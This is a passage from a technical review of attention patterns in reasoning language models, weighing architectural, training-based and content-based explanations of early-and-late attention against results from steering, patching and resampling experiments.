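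Salvatore and colleagues obtained a U shape by combining a uniform reward with extra reward at the end. Wu and colleagues needed answers at both ends to get one, but they didn't try that combination. More than one kind of training data can therefore lead to a U shape, and it isn't clear which kind ordinary text resembles. Xinyi Wu told MIT News that earlier and later words in a sentence are often more important, but a sentence is much shorter than a reasoning trace.

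These experiments measure recall or accuracy. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) measures attention itself, in GPT-2 models trained on ordinary text from Wikipedia. The models were given 500 common tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 tokens again. The study measured how attention from the second copy to the first changed with distance, leaving out the 50 positions on either side of the matching token. In selected heads of GPT-2 Small, the recency slope was 0 before training, 0.0015 after 1,000 steps and about 0.003 after 3,000. Many heads near the input also developed primacy.

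Training on ordinary text can thus produce both halves of the attention pattern. But GPT-2 learns its position vectors from scratch, so it had no usable information about distance when training began. On larger collections of web text, the heads' profiles were too irregular to summarise with a slope.

### Extending the argument to reasoning traces

Each step of a reasoning trace usually builds on the one before it, so training should reward attention to recent text. It should also reward attention to the opening, because later steps continue to depend on the restatement of the problem and the plan.

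Suppose a trace has ten steps, and each step after the first uses the first step and the one just before it. The answer likewise uses steps 1 and 10, so attention from the answer shows the early-and-late pattern. Attention from step 6 goes to steps 1 and 5 instead. Across the whole trace and the answer, step 1 is used ten times and every other step once, so the total shows primacy but no recency. The argument therefore predicts the early-and-late pattern for query tokens at the end of a trace, which fits the finding by Choi and colleagues on the end-of-thinking token.

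The predicted late peak is very narrow. The last tenth of the traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected contains about 14 sentences on average. If each step is one sentence and the answer needs only the final step, attention should concentrate on a small part of that tenth. Explaining a broader peak requires assuming that steps depend on several recent ones.

Strong dependence on the previous step doesn't guarantee attention to it. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to write out intermediate steps on simple tasks. In one task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and records after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each digit it writes depends on the last one it wrote and on the next digit of the input.

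The trained model used its two heads as follows:

1. The head in the first layer attended to the marker at the end of the input, which told the model how many steps it had already written.
2. The head in the second layer used that count to attend to the matching input digit.
3. The feedforward part of the second layer combined this digit with the previous result.

Neither head needed to attend to the previous result, because the query token was that result and the residual connection preserved it. The toy model therefore shows that a chain of dependent steps can produce almost no recency in the attention weights. Some recency is likely in a real trace, where a step takes many tokens and later tokens must collect information from the previous sentence. The toy model's first head also attended constantly to a marker just before the first step. This would look like a sink on an attention map,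 even though the model needed the marker to determine its position.

The training explanation has a different weakness for primacy, because the original question stays in the context and a step that needs the problem's conditions can attend to the question instead of the restatement. Training would then reward attention to the prompt rather than to the opening of the trace. The plan is a better candidate for explaining primacy because the prompt normally contains no copy of it. Bogdan and colleagues found that receiver heads in two distilled R1 models attend more to sentences that set out a plan than to sentences that calculate or recall facts. However, the planning sentences don't all come at the start, since a model may change its plan halfway through.

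Evidence from reasoning models supports only parts of the argument. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) notes that conclusions typically come at the end of a trace, which would make attending there useful. In the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, moving a planted hint from the start of the trace to the end raised its success rate only from 0.602 to 0.665, so any learned preference for the end had little effect on the answer. The central claim, that a model acquires a positional pattern because its training traces reward it, is extrapolated from word lists and toy tasks. Testing it would involve training one model on traces that open with a plan and another on traces that state the plan later, then comparing their attention on the same new text.

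### Comparing base and reasoning-trained models

If a base model and its reasoning-trained version have the same architecture and process the same text, any difference in their attention must come from training. Some related models, such as Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-Math-7B, have different RoPE settings. If each model writes its own trace, the difference in attention may also come from the text, since the reasoning-trained model might write more checks and restatements.

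Researchers could separate these effects by having both models read both sets of traces. If the pattern depends on which model reads the trace, reasoning training has changed how the model attends, but if it depends on which model wrote it, training has changed attention only by changing the text. If both models show the early-and-late pattern on every trace, reasoning training probably didn't create it, though pretraining still could have.

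Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with its thinking mode on and off. They found that its accuracy on multiple-choice questions varied less with the position of the correct option when thinking was on. The weights are the same in both modes, so the improvement must come from the extra text the model writes.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), the most detailed comparison of base and reasoning-trained models, identifies the components that contribute most to each model's typical response. It covers which attention heads matter but not where they attend. After distillation, about two-thirds of the base model's active heads were still active, along with many new ones. Supervised training on reasoning traces also added many heads, roughly half of them within the first 100 steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards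 correct answers, changed far fewer. If reasoning training does alter positional preferences, the change seems more likely to come from imitating traces than from reinforcement learning.

Park and colleagues used different text for the two models, because a base model might begin with "To determine" and a reasoning model with "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the new heads may therefore respond to the change in style. Disabling a group of new heads in the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. These changes are too small and inconsistent to show what the new heads do.

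*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) compares attention in vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning with attention in instruction-tuned ones. After reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens attended more to the image in the middle and later layers, while the early layers hardly changed. Further training can therefore redirect attention towards the input. But the measurement treats the whole image as one segment, and it doesn't show whether attention within the reasoning trace moved towards its beginning and end.

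### The reply from architecture

The U-shaped influence profile that Chowdhury found in untrained models persisted after pretraining, so any reasoning training would start from a model in which middle positions already have less influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues similarly describe the structural bias as a prior, a starting tendency that learning can strengthen or weaken.

The handicap may not be very large. In Chowdhury's formula, a token halfway through the input of a 24-layer model can have almost half the influence it would have if all tokens had equal influence. He expects a model to learn to use each position at a speed proportional to its influence, so it would learn to use that token at roughly half the average speed. A long training run could make up for this if using the token improved predictions on the training data.

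Results from recent models suggest that the starting bias needn't have much effect on accuracy. In a test with 20 English documents, Li and colleagues moved the one containing the answer through five positions. When the models answered without thinking, accuracy varied by 6.8 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 2.3 in the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 2.1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied by at least 22 points in the original *Lost in the Middle* experiment, which used different questions. The recent models still have causal masks and residual connections, but they are also larger than many earlier models, so training data alone may not explain the improvement.

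Chowdhury thinks the bias could be overcome. He proposes training models on more examples that require information from the middle, or penalizing errors there more heavily. If such training flattened the influence profile without any change to the architecture, it would show that the U shape survives ordinary pretraining because the data do too little to correct it.

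## The view that attention follows content

A reasoning trace usually begins with a restatement of the problem and a plan, and ends with a result. If later tokens attend to useful statements wherever they appear, attention will concentrate at the two ends because the useful statements are there. Position would then have no effect of its own, and a trace with its plan in the middle would draw attention there.

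There is good evidence that attention in some heads follows content. It is less clear that this produces the early-and-late pattern, because the same heads also attend to a lot of material in the middle.

### How content could produce the pattern

The argument depends on traces having a regular layout, which they seem to have. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from evidence to an explanation, charts what eight models write at each stage of a trace. On average, observations cluster in the first fifth, uncertainty and backtracking peak near the midpoint, and commitment to a hypothesis comes in the last fifth. Mathematical traces look similar: in those that Bogdan and colleagues labelled, the average position was about 0.1 for sentences setting up the problem and about 0.9 for statements of the final answer.

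Suppose a trace has ten parts of ten sentences each, and a useful sentence receives three times as much attention as one that is not useful. If six sentences in the first part are useful, five in the last and one in each of the rest, the first part receives 16% of the attention, the last 14% and each of the others about 9%. Attention is then highest early and late in the trace, although no head in the example attends to a sentence because of its position.

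The weak point of this view is that the ends of a trace may contain too few useful sentences. Only 2.4% of the sentences that Bogdan and colleagues labelled set up the problem, and 0.7% stated the final answer. In a trace of average length, that is about three setup sentences and one answer sentence. For content to raise the average attention to a whole tenth of the trace, plans and intermediate conclusions would have to cluster at the ends too.

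The argument also depends on heads that respond to content, and these exist even in models without reasoning training. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) sorted the heads of Qwen3-4B-Base by how far back they attend on average on GSM8K problems. In the 30% with the shortest average distance, the distance depended on the text. Inside a set phrase such as "by the way", these heads attended to the last few words, but at the start of a new phrase they attended much further back. Two neighbouring tokens can therefore attend over very different distances, which a fixed preference for nearby text doesn't explain.

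The 30% of attention heads with the longest reach concentrated on a few anchor tokens, mostly in definitions, intermediate results and decisions. Li and colleagues forced the model to write a different token either at one of these anchor positions or at a low-attention position. In 87% of trials, the change at the anchor position altered the wording of the text that followed more. The experiment did not measure whether the answer was correct.

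The anchors became denser towards the end of the response, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model consolidating its reasoning. Part of the increase may come from their measure, which averages the attention a token receives from later tokens within a fixed range of distances. Near the end, the response stops before the full range is covered, so the average includes only the closest later tokens. Since tokens tend to attend more to nearby text, late tokens would score higher even if content made no difference.

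*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) directly compares attention with human judgement. Three PhD students marked the sentences that determine the answer in 100 short stories about what characters believe. In 89% of the stories, all the marked sentences were among the three that received the most last-layer attention while the model reasoned and answered. But these sentences were in the supplied story, not the reasoning trace. The percentage also means less if the stories are short, because three sentences picked at random from a six-sentence story would include a single marked sentence half the time.

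### How answer tokens move through the trace

Zhang and colleagues saw the forward sweep in nine attention maps from selected reasoning-focus heads. Chen and colleagues found it on a larger scale, in the middle-to-late layers of a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They averaged the attention maps of 100 correct GSM8K solutions per model, and a soft diagonal band remained in all three averages. The attention centroid moved steadily from the start of the trace towards its end as the answer progressed.

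On MATH-500, the band still appeared in averages of 40 correct solutions but was broader and less regular. Chen and colleagues attribute this to longer traces with more detours.

Chen and colleagues also saw answer tokens attend repeatedly to a small number of steps, which they call semantic anchors. These were problem constraints, plans, reflections and conclusions. On an attention map, the anchors appear as bright spots away from the diagonal. The researchers call the combination of a forward-moving centroid and repeated attention to anchors "benign self-reading", and they interpret it as a sign that the model has committed to one solution.

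Three annotators examined solutions from the distilled Llama model to test whether the combination is associated with correct answers. A solution counted as showing or lacking the pattern only if all three agreed.

| Sample | Answer | Pattern present | Pattern absent | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | Correct | 159 | 12 | 2 |
| 200 random solutions | Incorrect | 3 | 23 | 1 |
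| 100 balanced solutions | Correct | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 balanced solutions | Incorrect | 4 | 46 | 0 |

In the random sample, 92% of the correct solutions showed the pattern, compared with 11% of the incorrect ones. In the balanced sample, the figures were 96% and 8%. This is a very strong association for a property of attention maps, though it would be more convincing with a numerical criterion for the pattern. Whether a map looks orderly is a matter of judgement, and an annotator who knew that an answer was wrong might be more likely to call its map disorderly.

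The annotation applies to the pattern as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the sweep or the anchors matter more. Both differ from the early-and-late pattern. A steady sweep gives every part of the trace the same total attention. Anchors can add attention to the beginning and end if they are constraints and conclusions, but anchors that are reflections can come anywhere.

Correct answers might also have tidier maps for a simpler reason. A trace that goes straight from the conditions to the result is easy to restate in order and more likely to be right. If the trace is full of false starts, the answer has no single path to follow. The less regular maps on MATH-500 fit this explanation, since they came from correct solutions. Attention would still follow content under this explanation, but disorderly attention would result from a poor trace rather than cause a wrong answer.

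One of the paper's examples comes close to separating attention from content. The problem says that Grady gives Gage 2/5 of his 20 red cubes and 1/3 of his 15 blue ones, and asks how many cubes Gage has if he "had" 10 red and 12 blue. The trace switches several times between 22, if those numbers already include the gift, and 35, if they don't. It settles on 35, the expected answer, but the model then answers incorrectly. Attention from the answer to the trace is spread out, without a clear diagonal, and its centroid moves back and forth within one region. But the trace also contains long arguments for 22, so even this failure may have come from the text. Chen and colleagues say such cases are rare.

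### The boundary score

Chen and colleagues turned their observations into a set of scores. Two of them deal directly with the ends of the trace, which makes this one of the few studies to build the early-and-late pattern into a measure of good attention. Let m be the share of attention that answer tokens give to the first 5% of the trace. An even spread would make m equal to 0.05. Chen and colleagues set a target 1.6 times as high, at 0.08, and calculate

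boundary score = (m − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08)

They do the same for the last 5%. A second function then converts the result into a mark between 0 and 1, which is highest when the boundary score is near zero and falls towards 0 when concentration is extreme.

| Share of attention on the first 5% | Boundary score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 (even spread) | −0.03 |
| 0.08 (target) | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 |
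| 0.50 | 0.46 |

The score is therefore higher for a mild early-and-late pattern than for a strong one. At the target, the two ends make up 10% of the trace and receive 16% of the attention, so a token at either end gets about 1.7 times as much as a token in between. An even spread misses the target by only 0.03, so it probably scores close to the maximum unless the second function is very steep.

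A strong early-and-late pattern would also conflict with the sweep. Suppose an answer token gives a share a of its attention to the two ends equally and the rest to a focus at position x. Its centroid is then

0.5 × a + (1 − a) × x

As x moves from 0 to 1, the centroid moves from 0.08 to 0.92 if a is 0.16, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 if a is 0.8. Attention from the answer can therefore follow the solution through the trace if the ends receive a little extra attention, but not if they receive most of it.

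Chen and colleagues chose the 8% target as a setting. They don't report it as the average for correct solutions, so it isn't a measurement of the pattern.

### What the steering experiments add

If mild attention to the ends helps a model answer, encouraging it should raise accuracy. Chen and colleagues tried to encourage good reading by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal vectors during generation. They computed the steering vector by subtracting the average internal vector over incorrect solutions from the average over correct ones. They used their scores only to choose which solutions to average, keeping the 80% of correct solutions with the highest total score and the 80% of incorrect solutions with the lowest.

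On GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP (a set of arithmetic word problems), the best gain over an unsteered model was 2.6 percentage points. On the harder AIME problems, the best gain was 6.6 points, or four more problems out of 60. The results below are for the distilled Llama model on GSM8K, and all the steered versions use the same basic method.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 85.8% |
| Ordinary steering, no selection by score | 86.7% |
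| Selection by content scores only | 87.3% |
| Selection by sweep scores only | 87.6% |
| Selection by both | 88.1% |
| Selection by both, steering only the answer | 86.6% |

The six content scores include the two boundary scores. Removing all six lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 87.6%, a difference of about seven problems in a test of roughly 1,300. Chen and colleagues didn't remove the boundary scores alone, so those two scores could have accounted for the whole half point, had a smaller effect, or even reduced accuracy.

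Even the comparison with ordinary steering is confounded. The ordinary method builds one vector from all the tokens in a solution and applies it throughout. Chen and colleagues build separate vectors for the trace and the answer, and some of their advantage may come from this split rather than from the scores. Testing separate vectors with random selection would show how much the split contributes.

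The other four content scores depend partly on whether a trace is correct, regardless of where attention goes. GPT-5 and Gemini labelled parts of each solution as good (such as constraints and correct intermediate steps) or bad (such as mistaken calculations), and the scores measure how much attention goes to each. An incorrect trace usually contains more bad text, so it would score worse even if its answer tokens attended at random.

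Answer-only steering is the most relevant version here because it leaves the trace unchanged. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the full method. This is some evidence that changing the model's state during the answer can produce more correct answers from the same kind of trace. But the gain doesn't show that answer tokens attended to different places, since the vector can affect any computation in the layers above it.

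### Receiver heads and the sentences they favour

Chen and colleagues' results concern answer tokens. The main evidence on whether attention within the reasoning trace follows content comes from the receiver heads that Bogdan and colleagues describe.

To find these heads, they average the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculate how much attention each sentence receives from all sentences at least four places later. This gives each head one score per sentence. They then measure how strongly the scores concentrate on a few sentences by their kurtosis:

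kurtosis = average of (score − mean score)⁴ / (variance of the scores)²

If one sentence out of 100 received all the attention, the kurtosis would be about 98. If ten sentences shared the attention equally, the kurtosis would be about 8. Reordering the sentences' scores leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so the method doesn't favour heads that attend to the start or end of the text. It also doesn't use the sentences' content, so any preference for a type of sentence isn't a product of the selection.

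Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have it on the other half too, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also largely attended to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the correlation was already 0.45 among heads chosen at random. Much of the similarity therefore comes from something that affects most heads, which could equally be content or position.

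Receiver heads in the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama models attended more to sentences that stated plans, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work. Calculations received very little attention in the Qwen model.

These preferences make sense if later steps depend more on what the model was trying to do and whether it worked than on how it did the arithmetic. Secondary sinks are an unlikely explanation because they are rare in both models, and they are often digits, so they should have raised the scores of calculations. Sentence length is a more plausible explanation. A line of arithmetic can contain many tokens that later steps don't use, and averaging over them lowers the line's score even if one result receives a lot of attention.

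Position could also contribute. Averaging over later sentences favours early ones, but late ones are close to every sentence that can attend to them. In a trace of 120 sentences, sentence 100 is at most 20 places from any sentence that can attend to it, while sentence 20 can be 100 places away. Leaving out the nearest sentences removes only part of this advantage. Bogdan and colleagues looked for signs that these effects invalidated their findings and found none, but made no further correction. Comparing plans with calculations at the same position in the trace would be a more direct check.

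Self-checks tend to come in the second half of a trace, and *AbductionBench* places uncertainty near the midpoint, so the preferences, if real, don't favour the two ends. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Receiver heads picked out sentences that divided the work into stages: a decision to convert the number to decimal, the conversion, a formula for the number of bits, the discovery that its result of 19 contradicted an earlier guess of 20, and two rounds of checking. These stages run from sentence 13 to sentence 62, with no large gap in the middle.

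The analysis is not well suited to detecting a late peak because Bogdan and colleagues exclude everything after the model has settled on an answer, which is where the final conclusions are. The receiver-head findings therefore support the claim that attention follows content, but not the claim that content produces the early-and-late pattern.

### Whether receiver heads matter for reasoning

If training on reasoning teaches a model to find the important sentences, a reasoning model should concentrate its attention more than its base model does. Bogdan and colleagues ran the reasoning model's traces through a base version of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so both models processed the same text. The most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model, measured over each model's top 16 heads. But the distilled Llama model showed no such difference from its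 base version, and the researchers call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

They also disabled receiver heads and measured accuracy on 32 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. For comparison, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers. The intact model answered 64.1% correctly.

| Heads disabled, out of 1,920 | Receiver heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
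| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 disabled, the gap of almost ten points was statistically significant (p = 0.02). In some late layers, more than half of the heads were on the receiver list, so the two groups had to overlap, which probably narrowed the gap.

Receiver heads therefore matter somewhat more than other heads, but the effect appears only when over a quarter of the model's heads are disabled. By then, disabling other heads has already lowered the score by 27 points. Disabling a head also removes everything it does, so the experiment can't show that losing attention to plans and checks caused the extra drop. The sentences these heads attend to most tend to have more effect on later sentences, though the correlation is weak.

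### Correct and wrong traces from the same model

In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compare correct and wrong responses to identical prompts. Their measure, step-saliency, starts from the same product of attention weight and gradient as the saliency in *SyncThink*. For a token t and an earlier token k, they calculate in each layer

saliency(t, k) = average over heads of | w(t, k) × ∂L(t)/∂w(t, k) |

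where w is the attention weight and L is the model's loss on token t. They rescale the scores of each token to sum to 1, then average them over all pairs of tokens in two steps. Because they take absolute values, a step that misleads the model counts as much as one that helps it.

Correct and wrong responses differed in two ways, which appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B-Preview and the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

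- In the shallowest quarter of the layers, tokens in correct traces drew on the question and several earlier steps. In wrong traces, they drew mostly on the current step and its immediate neighbours.
- In the deepest quarter, the answer's reliance on the trace declined in both cases but faster in wrong responses. There the answer drew mainly on itself and the last few steps.

In one AIME problem, the distilled model correctly derived two expressions, one containing −468 sin θ and the other +36 sin θ, but left out the second term when it added them. It used −468 where it needed −432, even though the missing term was already in the trace.

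By this measure, wrong responses have more recency and less primacy than correct ones. Chen and colleagues instead found that attention in wrong answers was diffuse. Attention only to the last few steps would put the centroid close to 1, whereas evenly spread attention would put it near 0.5. The two studies use different quantities and layers, so both could be right, but they describe different failures.

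Step length might exaggerate the first of the two differences. If half of a token's saliency goes to its own step, each token in that step receives an average of 0.025 when the step has 20 tokens and 0.05 when it has 10. Wrong traces with more short interjections would therefore show higher per-token saliency in the current step, even if the model distributed its saliency between steps in the same way.

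Xu and colleagues then tried to repair both failures during generation. In the shallow layers, they raised attention to the question if it fell below a minimum share, which they capped at 15%. Once the answer began, they did the same for the whole trace. In the deep layers, they added a small multiple of the previous step's average value vector to the first token of each new step. On the 2025 AIME, this raised the accuracy of the distilled 32-billion-parameter model from 54.9% to 66.7%. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with the shallow repair alone, 64.0% with the deep repair alone and 69.2% with both.

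The gains depended partly on dividing the trace into real steps. The method raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on graduate-level science questions from 65.2% to 70.3%, but only to 66.8% when Xu and colleagues placed the step boundaries at random. This suggests that the content of the steps matters.

It provides little information about the opening of the trace, though. The shallow repair protects the question during reasoning, then the whole trace during the answer, without favouring any part of it. The deep repair carries forward the previous step. No part of the method specifically restores attention to early reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the causal link between the saliency patterns and the gains as "suggestive rather than formally proved".

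### Whether a fixed bias can explain the difference

Two responses from the same model to the same prompt share the same weights, causal mask and positional encoding. If these alone determined attention, responses of equal length would have the same attention profile. A consistent difference in profile between correct and wrong responses therefore means something in the text affects attention.

Length does not seem to explain why Xu and colleagues found that early steps had less influence in wrong traces. Wrong traces are often longer, and a structural bias depends on length, but in Chowdhury's formula greater length increases the influence of the opening. In a 24-layer model with a 100-token prompt, doubling the length of a 4,000-token trace raises the influence of its opening from 4.45 to about 6.6 times an equal share. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes uniform attention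 and covers all layers together.

The structural bias can also vary a little with the text, because attention's share of each layer depends on the vectors the model is processing. The bias might therefore differ between a confident trace and a confused one, but the content would still cause that difference.

A fixed bias can explain anything that correct and wrong responses have in common. Suppose the first tenth of a trace receives 18% of the attention in correct responses and 13% in wrong ones. Content may account for the five-point difference. But both figures are at least three points above an even share of 10%, and that shared excess could come from the architecture, training or the usual layout of a trace. Comparing correct with wrong responses can't separate these causes.

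Correct and wrong traces differ in content, so the comparison doesn't show that poor attention causes wrong answers either. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) aligned traces by relative progress to rule out differences in length as the explanation, and still found that wrong traces spent a larger share of their length in heavy revision. In the last portion of traces on the 2024 AIME, the probability of heavy revision was nearly 10% for wrong traces and under 2% for correct ones. The end of a wrong trace is thus less likely to contain a settled conclusion for the model to use in its answer.

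Other studies find differences between correct and incorrect traces throughout their length. *TRACES* (2026), which labels each reasoning step by type, reports that incorrect traces switch more unpredictably between types and contain more loops. In *AbductionBench*, unresolved contradictions are more common in incorrect traces from the first steps. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) used 500 traces from five models to predict correctness from the order of the steps. Checking soon after reading the problem, and again after reaching an answer, was associated with correct results, while returning to the problem in the middle of a calculation was associated with errors.

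A model could apply the same rules of attention to every trace and still produce different attention profiles for correct and wrong ones, because their text differs. That would support the content view, but attention would not explain the errors. To test this, researchers could sample many answers from one finished trace and compare attention in the correct and incorrect ones. Since the trace would be identical, any difference that appeared before the answers diverged in wording would have to come from how the model used the trace.

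## Whether attended steps are the ones that change the answer

The explanations first disagree on whether the steps that receive the most attention are the ones the answer depends on. If attention follows content, they should be. If training produces the pattern, they should be too, at least in traces like those in the training data, because training rewards attention that improves the output. The other two explanations don't imply a match, since an attention sink draws attention without contributing much, and causal masking gives early tokens influence whatever they contain.

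Attention and causal importance match weakly. This result is hard to interpret because different tests of causal importance also agree only weakly with each other.

### Five causal tests

| Test | What researchers change | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | They stop the trace and make the model answer | Answers just before and just after a step |
| Resampling | They let the model rewrite a step and everything after it | Final answers with the original step and with a different one |
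| Attention suppression | They hide a step from later tokens but keep the text | Predictions for later tokens |
| Activation patching | They replace internal vectors at chosen tokens with vectors from another run | The answer with and without the replacement |
| Deletion | They remove a step from the text or the cache | Whether the model still answers correctly |

The tests differ in what they hold fixed. When researchers delete a step, the rest of the trace still contains any conclusions the model drew from it, so the step can look unimportant. Resampling removes those conclusions too, while suppression keeps them and blocks only direct attention to the step.

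Which kinds of sentences change the answer most can depend on the test. Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer 100 times at every sentence of their traces, and found that calculations changed the answers most. When they resampled sentences instead, plans and expressions of uncertainty had larger effects than calculations. A calculation brings the model closer to an answer it can state, but an earlier plan may already have determined that the model would do that calculation.

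In the problem about the binary length of 66666, the decision to convert the number to decimal sharply raised the chance of a correct answer under resampling. The forced-answer test missed this effect because the model had decided on the conversion by then but hadn't done it.

### Necessity and advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, separate two meanings of importance. A step is necessary if the answer would have changed had the model written something substantively different. A step has a high advantage if it makes an outcome more likely than it was just before the model wrote the step:

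A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the step. V(s) is the probability of the outcome when the model continues freely from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability after it writes step a. The outcome can be the correct answer or whatever answer the trace reached.

Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Boolean expression. Suppose a model has to evaluate "(true and false) or false" and writes that the part in brackets is false. The answer depends on this step, because a model that wrote "true" there would probably have answered "true". But if the model always gets the problem right, V and Q are both 1, so the step's advantage is 0.

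The two quantities are closely related. If the model writes the step with probability p and something different otherwise, then V(s) is p × Q(s, a) + (1 − p) × Q(s, not a). Substituting this into the definition gives

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, not a)]

The part in square brackets measures necessity. Suppose replacing a step with a different one would cut the chance of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.1. If the model writes the original step half the time, that step's advantage is 0.4. If the model writes it 95% of the time, the advantage is only 0.04, though the answer depends on the step just as much.

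Attention should probably track necessity more closely than advantage. An answer token that restates a calculated value has to get that value from somewhere, no matter how predictable the calculation was, so heavy attention to a step with no advantage is not evidence against the content view.

However, necessity is harder to measure. Bogdan and colleagues count only replacements that differ in meaning, so if the model writes nearly the same sentence 95 times out of 100, their estimate uses only five continuations. They also compare answers by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Du and colleagues object that KL divergence doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its final answer or away from it, and that changes among irrelevant answers can inflate it.

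Few steps have a large effect on the chance of reaching a trace's final answer. Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations at each step and called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed this chance by more than 0.1. In Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps on five sets of mathematics problems were consequential, and the share was lower with thinking on. In one geometry problem, a self-check that uncovered a sign error raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, while an earlier self-check with similar wording had no effect.

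Sometimes no step has much effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 moral judgement questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the traces without the hint and 15% of those with it. Attention weights don't directly reflect this difference, because they sum to 1 whether or not any step matters.

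### Attention compared with resampling

The most direct comparison of attention with causal effects comes from Bogdan and colleagues' 20 mathematics traces. They scored each sentence by the attention it received from later sentences in the 64 most concentrated receiver heads. They then used resampling to estimate the sentence's effect on each later sentence:

effect of i on j = P(j appears if the model keeps i) − P(j appears if the model replaces i)

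A sentence counts as appearing if the continuation contains one with a similar meaning. In one problem about printing page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, which began that count, by 0.39. Some sentences make later ones less likely, so the researchers averaged the absolute values of these effects.

The rank correlation between attention and effect on later sentences averaged 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.30. Effects on the final answer may differ.

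A correlation of 0.22 is weak. The ranking by attention accounts for roughly 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in the ranking by effect. If the two measures are roughly normally distributed, then for two sentences picked at random from a trace, the one with more attention has the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The interval excludes zero, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance, but position may account for part of it. Both measures average over later sentences and leave out the nearest ones. If both tend to be higher in the same part of a trace, they will correlate even if attention does not depend on what the sentences contain.

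Noise, by contrast, could make the correlation look lower than it is. With 100 continuations on each side, the difference between two probabilities near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07. Several of the effects in the page-number problem are between 0.06 and 0.12, so they are hard to tell from noise. Taking absolute values also makes noise look like an effect, especially for sentences that the model rarely replaces with something different. Calculations are often like this, so noise can inflate their measured effects even though they receive little attention from receiver heads.

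Bogdan and colleagues measured how strongly each sentence affected each later one in two ways, by suppressing attention and by resampling. The two sets of effects had an average rank correlation of 0.20, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.27, and the correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where indirect routes matter less. Attention's correlation with resampling effects was 0.22, so it predicts them about as well as an actual intervention does. The comparison is rough because the 0.22 is across sentences and the 0.20 is across pairs of sentences. Still, the low correlation for attention may be due as much to the resampling measure as to attention.

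Suppression also depends on attention. Hiding a sentence that no head attends to changes nothing, so only attended sentences can score highly. Hiding one that contains a sink can change a lot, because the sink's weight is redistributed to other tokens. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to a newline and researchers hide the newline, the head's other weights all grow by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Later predictions may then shift even though the newline carried no information.

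How well attention matches importance also depends on the type of sentence. Receiver heads attend strongly to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks. Resampling shows that plans and expressions of uncertainty have large effects on the answer, but self-checks have smaller ones, probably because most checks confirm a result the model already had. Later steps may depend on a result having passed the check, but replacing the check would seldom change the result.

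Attention is least useful for finding important steps when those steps are calculations. Receiver heads in the distilled Qwen model direct little attention to calculations, although these steps change forced answers the most. Du and colleagues found that calculations were also among the steps most often consequential in correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking on.

### Patching activations in the trace

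Zhang and colleagues found in patching experiments that changing the internal vectors of key tokens in the trace could flip the answer. The evidence suggested that information moves from the trace to the answer in the middle layers.

The effect of a patch depends on the layer because it can change only what the model computes afterwards. If replacing a token's vector at layer 10 changes the answer but replacing it at layer 25 doesn't, attention must have moved the relevant information to other tokens between those layers. Most of the reasoning-focus heads are also in the middle layers, so they could plausibly be the ones that move it.

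In the controlled setting that Zhang and colleagues used, patching shows that the models' answers depend at least partly on the reasoning trace, not on the question alone. It doesn't show that the reasoning-focus heads carry information from the trace to the answer, because a changed vector can affect the answer through any head in the layers above, or through other tokens that attend to it first. Patching key tokens also doesn't show whether heavily attended tokens matter more than those that receive little attention.

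A more specific test would patch the same tokens but give the patched vectors to only some heads. If the answer flipped when only the reasoning-focus heads received them, attention in those heads would be one way the trace affects the answer. If it flipped only when the other heads received them, the forward sweep would look much less important.

### A counting task in which attention and use come apart

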